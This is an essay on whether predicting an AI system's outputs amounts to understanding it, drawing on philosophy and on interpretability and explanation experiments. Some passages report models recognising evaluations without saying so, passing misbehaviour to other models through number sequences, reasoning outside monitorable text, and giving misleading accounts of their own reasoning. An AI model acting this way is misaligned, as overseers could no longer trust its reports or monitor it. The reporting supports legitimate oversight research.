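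Wilkenfeld doesn't count every compression as understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a shorthand for that run doesn't help anyone understand the proof, because people don't reconstruct proofs that way. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the flagpole case. The equation compresses a list of poles and shadows equally well whether we use it to calculate a shadow's length from a pole's height or the reverse, but only the pole's height explains the shadow's length. Wilkenfeld can reply that in some settings the useful information is causal. In that case compression is at most part of understanding, and we also need to know what causes what.

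### Block's machine and Dennett's Martians

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. Nobody could build it, because the list would be too long. A thousand common words give 10³⁰ strings of ten words, and although most are nonsense, an hour of talk is far longer than ten words. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

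Block uses *psychologism* for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every actual and possible input, and only one of them might be intelligent. In practice, asking about this morning's news would expose any machine whose replies were written last year, but the machine could still match an intelligent system if its programmers had guessed the news correctly.

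Block was asking whether the machine is intelligent, not whether an observer understands it, but his example bears on both questions. If an observer had a complete table of the machine's replies and another for a person who talks in exactly the same way, the tables would be identical, so the observer could not tell from them which of the two was thinking about the questions. The clerk also resembles the machine, because both get every answer right by finding a stored entry. Anyone who denies that the machine understands its conversations therefore has some reason to deny that the clerk understands the planner.

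In "True Believers", an essay in *The intentional stance*, Daniel Dennett imagined even better predictors, Martians who know physics perfectly and forecast Wall Street particle by particle. They can predict days ahead which ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone there as having beliefs or desires. Dennett argued that they would miss something real. When a broker orders 500 shares, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but they don't see that countless other movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

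Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human at prediction. They watch a woman on the telephone, who asks her husband to buy wine because he is bringing his boss home for dinner. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction after an immense calculation, and cannot see how the human managed it with so little information.

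In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. Five squares in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves one square diagonally every four steps. Somebody who predicts where a glider will be after 400 steps by applying these rules to every square of a 200 by 200 board has to make 16 million updates. Somebody who has noticed how gliders move can divide 400 by four and work out that it will have moved 100 squares diagonally, provided that nothing is in the way. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every square, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern.

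Dennett was mainly arguing about whether beliefs are real, but his Martian example also suggests that the clerk would need more than access to the planner's inner workings to understand it. The Martians know where every particle is, and they still miss the pattern that a human sees at once. Looking inside a system helps only if we can find an order there at the right level of detail.

### One opaque model predicting another

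Suppose the planner is a neural network, and the army trains a second neural network to forecast its recommendations. The forecasts are always right, but nobody can tell how either network works. An officer can use the forecaster to find out what the planner would recommend for any input.

Wilkenfeld discusses almost the same case and says that people who only know which button starts an extensive predictive program do not understand much. By contrast, a scientist whose computer has just frozen usually still understands the phenomenon, because they know what kind of result to expect and how to use the theory. If the officer's laptop freezes, the officer knows no more about the planner than anyone else in the room.

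Kuorikoski and Ylikoski credit some understanding to a person and a tool together, so they might be more willing to say that the officer and the laptop understand the planner. With the laptop, the officer can at least answer questions about how the recommendation depends on the inputs. But the forecaster learned only from the planner's outputs, so if programmers alter the planner, the forecasts will describe the old version until somebody retrains the forecaster. We also don't know whether the forecaster learned the planner's rule or a different one that gives the same answers. To find out, we would have to examine two opaque networks instead of one.

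The forecaster could still be useful for research. A scientist could use it to generate as many rows as they liked and then search them for a short rule, much as Vafa and colleagues searched their network's force predictions for a formula. If the search succeeded, the scientist would learn something from the rule that the officer never learned by pressing the button.

### The same outputs from different internals

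Suppose a factory makes three versions of the planner with 20 reports. The *counter* adds up the reports that favour south and checks whether there are at least 11. The *stored table* contains all 1,048,576 recommendations and looks up the right one. The *double counter* has a spare counter that takes over when part of the main one breaks. The clerk's table is correct for all three, so the clerk cannot use it to work out which version is on the desk.

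| | One part breaks | Programmers raise the threshold from 11 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | If the part that reads the bridge report sticks at "no", 92,378 recommendations change | They change one number |
| Stored table | If one entry gets corrupted, one recommendation changes | They rewrite 167,960 entries |
| Double counter | No recommendation changes | They change two numbers |

If the programmers forget the spare counter, the double counter will work as they intended until part of the main counter breaks, then go back to the old threshold. Nobody could foresee this change from the outputs.

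The clerk could try to include damage in the table by treating each part as another input, either working or broken. With 100 parts and 20 reports, the table would have 2¹²⁰ rows, or about 10³⁶. The clerk would also have to open the planner to find out what the parts were.

Real networks have redundant components too. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe tests in which the small language model GPT-2 had to complete a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. Certain components copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When researchers suppressed one of these, components in later layers compensated. In another study, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that was enough to perform a task, discouraging each search from reusing connections found in earlier searches. They found several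 sets with little overlap.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using separate pathways. One estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry, and add the tens. Both methods give 95, but we would expect damage to cause different mistakes in each. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. If Claude lost the pathway for the last digit, its answer would probably be close to 95 but often end in the wrong digit.

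Retraining can also reveal differences that outputs conceal. If an officer corrects one recommendation, the stored table changes in one row, but a network that has learned to count might shift its threshold and change thousands of other recommendations. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) reports that a language model can pass on a trait, such as a tendency to misbehave, to a second model trained only on number sequences the first one wrote. This happens only if both models started their original training from the same random settings, so the same training data can change one model's behaviour and not another's because of a difference in their internals. Unlike the three imaginary planners, these models are real, but they provide weaker evidence because their outputs were not identical beforehand.

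### What researchers can find out about a large model

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, long hoped to explain them completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

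One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers can already explain some abilities well. Queloz and Beckmann recount how researchers found 28 neurons that do several kinds of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what else a doctor should check. It first suggested disturbed vision, a symptom of preeclampsia,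 which is a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The researchers found internal activity that represented preeclampsia, and when they suppressed it, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. Nobody could have done this with only a table of the model's outputs.

According to *AI safety at the frontier*, the diagrams that researchers used in the preeclampsia case explain what the model does on only a minority of prompts.

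*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of the tools for translating activity into text. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Unlike the officer's forecaster, these copies learn from the original model's internals. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check the descriptions by other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool picked up signs that the model recognised some tests as tests without saying so. *AI safety at the frontier* reports that these signs appeared in more than 5 percent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. The tool also gave this reading in about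 4 percent of ordinary conversations, so a result just above 5 percent is weak evidence by itself.

Other tools read out concepts from a model's middle layers, before the model produces an answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, which finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

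Some researchers are much more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that, counting each direction of a neuron's activity separately, about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters but calls the idea a working hypothesis. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that outsiders don't know whether its methods apply to leading labs' models with non-public designs. Even if they do, having only a list of what each neuron responds to would leave us a little like Dennett's Martians, because such a list is closer to a parts list than to an account of how the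 parts produce an answer.

### Does the remainder matter?

Queloz and Beckmann use the term "indifferentists" for people who think we needn't worry about how a model works as long as it produces the outputs we want. Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, gives a more philosophical reason for putting prediction first. Walters argues that, from an evolutionary point of view, the skills that make up understanding must be good for something. They can't be good only for gaining more understanding, since they would then be useless to someone who already understood everything. Such a person would still need to make predictions, so Walters proposes that the skills are for prediction.

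Walters also mentions J. D. Trout's complaint that philosophers disagree about most of the central features of understanding. This disagreement may be a reason to doubt that understanding adds anything to prediction. But even if the purpose of understanding is to predict, it doesn't follow that everyone who predicts understands, just as the fact that pumps are for raising water doesn't mean that everyone who raises water has a pump. Some people carry it uphill in buckets.

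Queloz and Beckmann reply to the indifferentists with the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. Knowing that the model got 95 percent on a test doesn't help her much, because this patient is unusual. She could look at how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is trying to find out. This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on an ordinary track record, but it doesn't work against someone with a complete table of the model's outputs. That person already knows what the model will answer about the unusual patient, though not whether the answer is right.

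The indifferentist's case is strongest if the planner will never break, nobody will ever alter it, and the clerk can find any row instantly. The one-line rule would then only save paper and satisfy the clerk's curiosity. We could say that the clerk fully understands the planner's behaviour but not its workings, or that the clerk does not understand the planner, and the choice would not affect anything the clerk does with it. But an army that updates its planner every few months would need a new table each time, and the old table would not show which rows had changed.

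## What do experiments show when prediction and understanding are tested separately?

No real predictor has a table nearly as complete as the clerk's. Experimenters have tested people, and more recently language models, on from a few dozen to several thousand cases. They have measured quite different things and called them all understanding. Some asked people to predict a system's outputs, some asked them to control or explain the system, and some asked only how well they felt they understood it.

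To keep these apart, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, divide the understanding of an AI system into six abilities. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April:

- *Recognising* is knowing what an output stands for. A hiring manager who sees "10" beside April's name knows that she came tenth.
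- *Assessing* is judging whether an output is adequate, for example whether tenth place is unfair to April.
- *Predicting* is anticipating the output. A consultant who has sent many clients to this company may be able to say that April will rank well.
- *Intervening* is acting on the system to achieve a goal. April might add a detail to her application that she knows will raise her rank, or a developer might change the code to make it fairer.
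- *Explaining* is saying what caused an output, or how the system's parts work together to produce it.
- *Designing* is specifying the parts of a system, and how they fit together, so that it does what somebody needs.

Speith and colleagues draw these abilities as a pyramid because those near the top are usually harder to acquire, but a person can have one without having those below it. An engineer who can explain exactly how the system ranked April may know too little about the job to judge whether the ranking was reasonable.

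People can also assess an output that they could not have predicted. If an image classifier labels a person as a gorilla, anyone can see the mistake without having expected that label. Similarly, a commander might find a fault in a plan that nobody on the staff expected the software to propose. Conversely, April's consultant may predict her rank correctly without knowing whether she deserves it.

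So if assessing is a kind of understanding, some understanding does not require prediction. A critic could say that noticing the gorilla mistake requires understanding people and gorillas, not the classifier. That seems right for obvious mistakes, but judging whether April's ranking was unfair may require knowing how the system used her application.

### Controlling a factory without being able to describe it

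The best-known evidence that skill and explanation can come apart is from a simulated sugar factory. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to manage it. In each round the participant chose how many workers to employ, the computer replied with the factory's output, and the aim was to reach a target output and stay there. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* is the output in thousands of tonnes, the program calculated

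*P*(new) = 2*W* − *P*(previous) + a random −1, 0 or 1

Participants did not know this formula, and it is hard to guess. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tonnes, the target is 9,000, and the manager hires 900 workers. Leaving out the random part, output jumps to 12,000 tonnes. If the manager keeps the same workforce, output then alternates between 6,000 and 12,000 tonnes. To reach the target, the manager has to take the midpoint between the previous output and the target, here 7,500 tonnes, and hire about one worker for every 10 tonnes, which means 700 or 800 workers.

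With practice, people got better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Telling them how to control the factory improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked.

Each kind of training improved one ability and left the other unchanged, so the two abilities seem to depend at least partly on different knowledge. A low score on a questionnaire would be weaker evidence of this by itself, since it might only mean that the questions were hard. Dienes and Berry (1997) reviewed this and similar research and concluded that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions.

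It is less clear what the good managers knew. They may simply have remembered which workforce had worked after which output, which would amount to a small piece of the clerk's table. They may also have done badly on the questions because they had seen only part of the factory's behaviour. A manager who quickly gets the output to 9,000 tonnes and keeps it there learns very little about how the factory behaves at 3,000. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses other difficulties in testing whether knowledge is explicit. The experiments show that people can control a system well and still answer questions about it badly, but they only suggest that the managers had knowledge they could not have put into words.

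Knowing how a device works can still make people better at using it. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught people to operate a simple control panel, described as the controls of a "phaser bank" on the Starship Enterprise. One group learned the procedures by rote. Another first studied a diagram of the components behind the panel, with a few pages of explanation. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and more often dropped unnecessary steps. They also found it much easier to work out procedures they had not been taught. Kieras notes in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the Star Trek story made no difference.

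Knowing which control affected which component helped the phaser operators, but general principles about how such devices work did not. This may partly explain why instruction helped them so much more than it helped the sugar managers. Someone who knows that a switch feeds power to a particular component can work out exactly which switch to press, whereas someone given advice about running a factory still has to turn it into a number of workers in every round.

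Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of everyday devices. Speith and colleagues note that these experiments treated the ability to explain a device as the measure of understanding it. Rozenblit and Keil did not ask participants to predict anything, and a person who cannot explain a zip can still predict what it will do. The experiments therefore separate the feeling of understanding from the ability to explain, but they do not show how either relates to prediction.

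### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Researchers who build explanations for AI systems have often used prediction as their test. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) state in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that we understand the rules a model uses if we can use them to predict its output correctly. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict how image classifiers would label photographs.

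In an experiment by Colin and colleagues, each person saw five photographs with the labels a classifier had given them. Some people also saw heat maps marking the areas that had most influenced each label. Everyone then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new photographs without heat maps, and completed this exercise three times. The researchers left the maps out of the test because a map can reveal the label without helping anyone understand how the classifier works.

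In one task the classifier was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had never seen a heat map predicted 63 percent of its labels, and people who had seen the most useful kind predicted 84 percent. In a task with leaves from two plant families, people without maps reached 79 percent, and people with the three kinds of map that clearly helped reached 82 to 86 percent. No kind of map helped in the third task, which used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heat map shows which part of an image affects the classifier's decision but not what about that part matters. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier is using its shape or its colour.

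Their title makes prediction necessary for understanding, but in their test they treat it as sufficient. This is fairly reasonable in the wolf task. The classifier got half the photographs wrong, so anyone who just identified the animal would have scored 50 percent. People who scored 84 percent must have noticed something about the backgrounds. But they might have noticed only that the photographs classified as "wolf" were brighter, which would have let them predict nearly as well as knowing about the snow. To find out which they had noticed, the researchers would have needed edited photographs, such as the same husky on snow and on pale sand.

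Colin and colleagues also found that some of the methods whose maps scored best on a standard measure of faithfulness to the classifier were among the least helpful to people. This suggests that an explanation can be accurate but too hard to use.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI's outputs with using the AI. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI was right three-quarters of the time. For half the meals, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

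In the prediction experiment, 183 people knew how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 percent of the time, whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients. In the decision experiment, a different group judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent when they saw its recommendation, and 74 percent when they also saw an explanation. In this experiment, the type of explanation made a difference. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who saw lists of ingredients.

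A researcher who ran only the prediction experiment would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good. In Speith and colleagues' terms, they were equally good for predicting, but the plates were better than the ingredient lists for assessing. A list might include "avocado" when the picture showed an apple, and people who were busy with their own decision may not have checked. Nobody took part in both experiments, so we don't know whether the people who predicted the AI best would also have been good at catching its mistakes.

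People's opinions were also a poor guide. Those making decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 percent preferred that version, although they missed its mistakes more often. Those making predictions preferred the similar plates. The 74 percent score was no better than accepting every recommendation, which would have scored about 75 percent.

When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to think aloud while deciding, most preferred the plates, as did the people who had only made predictions. The researchers suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more carefully. That would fit the sugar factory experiment, where instruction helped only people who talked as they worked, but 11 people are too few to show it.

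### Language models that predict other language models

Many of the experiments from 2026 use language models as the predictors, since a model can make thousands of predictions for little money. These experiments usually measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an observer who has seen a question and a model's answer can predict the model's answer to an altered question. The observer makes predictions with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. If accuracy is higher with the explanation, the explanation contained something this observer could use.

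Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, the newest from late 2025. Five language models, and no people, made the predictions. A typical question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease. The altered question described another real patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The study used 7,000 such pairs from medicine, business and ethics.

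The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 36.5 percent of the possible improvement.

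The results for people are weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, after seeing its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", they might predict its answer about a sports car. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without GPT-4's explanations of its answers and 63.4 percent with them. That is roughly 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. But the explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

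The explanations therefore made people much more confident that they could predict GPT-4 but hardly improved their predictions. Some of that added confidence may have come from predicting a second time, because participants always predicted without the explanation first. Colin and colleagues had criticised this design in earlier work and assigned different people to each condition.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions, and explanations helped the models far more than they helped the people. They raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. Results from model predictors, including Mayne and colleagues' results, are therefore not evidence about how much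 an explanation helps a person.

### Knowing the model or knowing the subject

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. Suppose a model explains its diagnosis by correctly describing how heart disease develops. An observer who learns some medicine from this will be better at predicting the diagnoses of any competent model, including ones that reason differently.

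Hong and Roth measured this effect in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). They had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain for the three models |
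|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by another model to read more smoothly | about 2 |
| The single most influential word | about 0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most. It also helped when Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama itself and about 18 when it predicted the other two models. So most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage, and a smaller part from information about Llama.

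In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine. It switched to the correct prediction, that the model would give no answer, after seeing reasoning that included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied that fact. This kind of help is likely in this test because the second question was another question about the same passage rather than a small change to the first.

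Mayne and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models on the same data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the behaviour of one of them. The model predicting itself did no better than the other. The two findings are compatible, because a model might include something useful about itself in an explanation and still gain no advantage from self-knowledge in predicting its own stranger behaviour, which is what Karvonen and colleagues studied. Self-knowledge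 in these models is plausible but has not been established.

### Explanations that mislead

Karvonen and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 attempts.

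After watching the 30 attempts, anybody could have predicted the next one with near certainty. But a person who believed the model's reasoning would have kept predicting *Phineas and Ferb* after the list changed. The false explanation would have misled people only after that change, when they would most have needed an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues counted how often something similar happened in their tests, calling an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to a wrong prediction. About 6 to 15 percent of explanations met this definition, and the smallest models had the highest rates. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men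 and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues did not find that bias explained most misleading explanations, although this looks like hidden bias. In predictions of people's income, for example, explanations were more likely to mislead when the altered case changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex or race. The main problem seems to have been that the models were poor at describing how they used the facts that mattered most.

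People can make a similar mistake. Hong and Roth describe participants who predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading its explanation. One had read a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous, but the comparison had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

The same explanations can help one predictor and harm another. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated process that finds odd behaviour in language models and tests its causes. In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers that were not a maximum and a minimum. When the process renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The process produced thousands of other investigations, each recording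 which changes to the prompt altered the behaviour and which did not.

The researchers trained two models on these records to explain their own behaviour. Five other language models, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether specific changes to a prompt would change that behaviour. The explanations helped none of the five before the training, but afterwards they helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones worse.

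Karvonen and colleagues give a plausible reason why the explanations helped weak predictors more than strong ones. The trained models had learned to name specific causes with great confidence, and they were often wrong. Even an unreliable hint helped a weak predictor, which had little idea what would happen. A strong predictor could already work out a good deal from the original exchange, and the explanation sometimes led it to abandon a correct judgment. If this is right, a misleading explanation may do most harm to the people who know most about the system, though nobody has yet run this comparison with human experts and beginners.

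### Picking out a cause and naming one

Judging whether a suggested change would matter is easier than saying unprompted what caused something. Karvonen and colleagues tested both abilities with posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. A user gave an opinion on each post before asking Qwen3-8B for its verdict, for example by saying they were pretty sure the writer had done nothing wrong. The researchers used only cases in which Qwen's verdict matched the user's opinion. Without the opinion, Qwen would have given a different verdict in half of these cases and the same verdict in the other half.

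For each of these cases, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether removing the opinion would change Qwen's verdict. Opus said yes in 67 percent of the cases where it would and in 12 percent of those where it would not. When asked why Qwen had reached its verdict, Opus blamed the user's opinion every time. Opus could often tell when the opinion had mattered, but its explanations did not distinguish those cases from the others.

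Qwen3-8B showed a similar gap after training. A copy trained to predict the effect of changes predicted that the opinion mattered in 82 percent of the cases where it did and 9 percent of those where it did not. A copy trained to write explanations attributed the answer to the opinion in 84 percent of the first group and 82 percent of the second. The result for Opus is better evidence that a model can have one ability without the other, because a single model did both tasks, while the two copies of Qwen had different training.

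An explanation that is the same in every case cannot help anyone tell which verdicts would have changed without the user's opinion. Opus's explanation that "the user's opinion influenced it" may still be partly true in some cases where the verdict would have been the same. If two people push a car together, each push helps to move it, even if one person could have moved it alone.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help Opus predict the effects of changes. None improved on reading the exchange alone. One was the tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that translates activity into text. Its text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered. The tools had done better in earlier tests on models that researchers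 had trained to hide something. They may be better at revealing that an unexpected idea is present than at showing what depends on what.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared how well a language model performed tasks with how well it explained what it did. In one task, the model adjusted settings to make programs run faster and explained each adjustment. Its changes improved speed 72 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of its explanations matched the measurements. In one run, its explanation was that it was reducing how often the processor had to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran about 1 percent faster, but the number of fetches hardly changed.

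The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training of a neural network. Ninety percent of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 percent of its changes helped. In one case, it correctly explained why training had become unstable, but its fix failed.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the model relied on rules of thumb when it could not see what the processor was doing, and on the evidence when it could watch the training directly. But the two tasks also differed in difficulty and in how many settings the model could change, and an explanation could match the measurements by coincidence. So this is only suggestive evidence that acting and explaining are separate abilities in language models. The sugar factory experiment is better evidence that they are separate in people, because the experimenters changed the participants' training and kept the task the same.

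### What a prediction score can establish

A gain in prediction shows that one observer could use an explanation to anticipate one set of outputs, and the result depends on both the observer and the outputs. Before seeing any explanations, Hong and Roth's volunteers correctly predicted 36 percent of GPT-4's answers to one kind of altered question and 82 percent of its answers to another. Explanations changed their accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, so a researcher could make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing the questions.

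A zero gain is also hard to interpret. Some altered questions were so close to the original that participants already predicted the answer correctly, so even a perfect explanation could not have helped them. Mayne and colleagues' formula accounts for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement, but when that room is small, a few lucky guesses can change the result a lot.

Wrong predictions can be more informative than right ones. If a model picks *Phineas and Ferb* because it is famous, it should pick that title anywhere in the list. When the model stops picking it once it is at the end of the list, the explanation must be wrong or at least badly incomplete. A correct prediction would have been much weaker evidence for the explanation, since a model that favoured cartoons, or titles with two names, would have made the same choice.

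Prediction scores don't measure whether a system's outputs are good. If the researchers hadn't told people in the meal experiment which meals were fatty, those people could have predicted all of the AI's answers without knowing which ones were.

None of these experiments tested whether the same person succeeds in familiar cases and fails in changed ones, as the aide does. Colin and colleagues tested people on new photographs of the same kind, and Hong and Roth tested them only on altered questions. To find out how common this pattern is, researchers would have to let people watch a system until they predicted it well, change one thing that had always stayed the same, and ask the same people to predict it again. What-if questions like those in the benchmark that Barman and colleagues proposed would show whether any of these people had anticipated the failure.

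## When is a record of predictable behaviour enough to rely on a system?

Most people rely on machines they don't understand. Few airline passengers could say how an autopilot works, but it seems reasonable for them to fly anyway. Philosophers who defend this attitude often appeal to *reliabilism*, the view that trust in a process is justified by its tendency to give correct results, whether or not anyone can say why it does. Alvin Goldman gave a well-known version of it in 1979. On this view, a child who counts four apples doesn't need a theory of numbers to be justified in believing there are four, because counting small numbers of things usually gives the right answer.

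Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

### Durán's conditions

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this *computational reliabilism* to machine learning. Durán asks whether people have designed, tested and maintained a system in ways that make it likely to be right. The rival view is that we are justified in believing an output only if somebody can show how the algorithm reached it. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical papers and data for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19, and picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib. Someone who held the rival view would trace the links between genes, diseases and drugs that led the system to baricitinib.

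Durán calls an instrument reliable if it *would* usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A good record so far is not enough, because a gambler can guess ten coin tosses in a row by luck. A new thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that the relevant cases are the kinds in which people use the system for a particular task.

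Since nobody can observe this tendency directly, Durán looks for three types of evidence:

- *Technical performance*, such as accuracy, low error rates and tolerance of unfamiliar data.
- *Scientific practice*, meaning how far the system draws on accepted theories and on people who know the subject.
- *Social scrutiny*, in which other people debate the results, try to reproduce them and decide which errors they can tolerate.

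Durán thinks high accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would pick out the criminal about 95 percent of the time. When they retrained it on randomly labelled photographs, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had not succeeded with the real labels only by memorising the photographs. Durán still counts it as unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

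Durán also doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs, which is a good reason for any reliabilist to reject the network. His complaint about criminology wouldn't give a strict reliabilist such a reason. If the network scored as well on all photographs, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its verdicts whatever criminologists thought. So Durán's theory seems to require that somebody understand the subject, even though nobody has to understand the algorithm.

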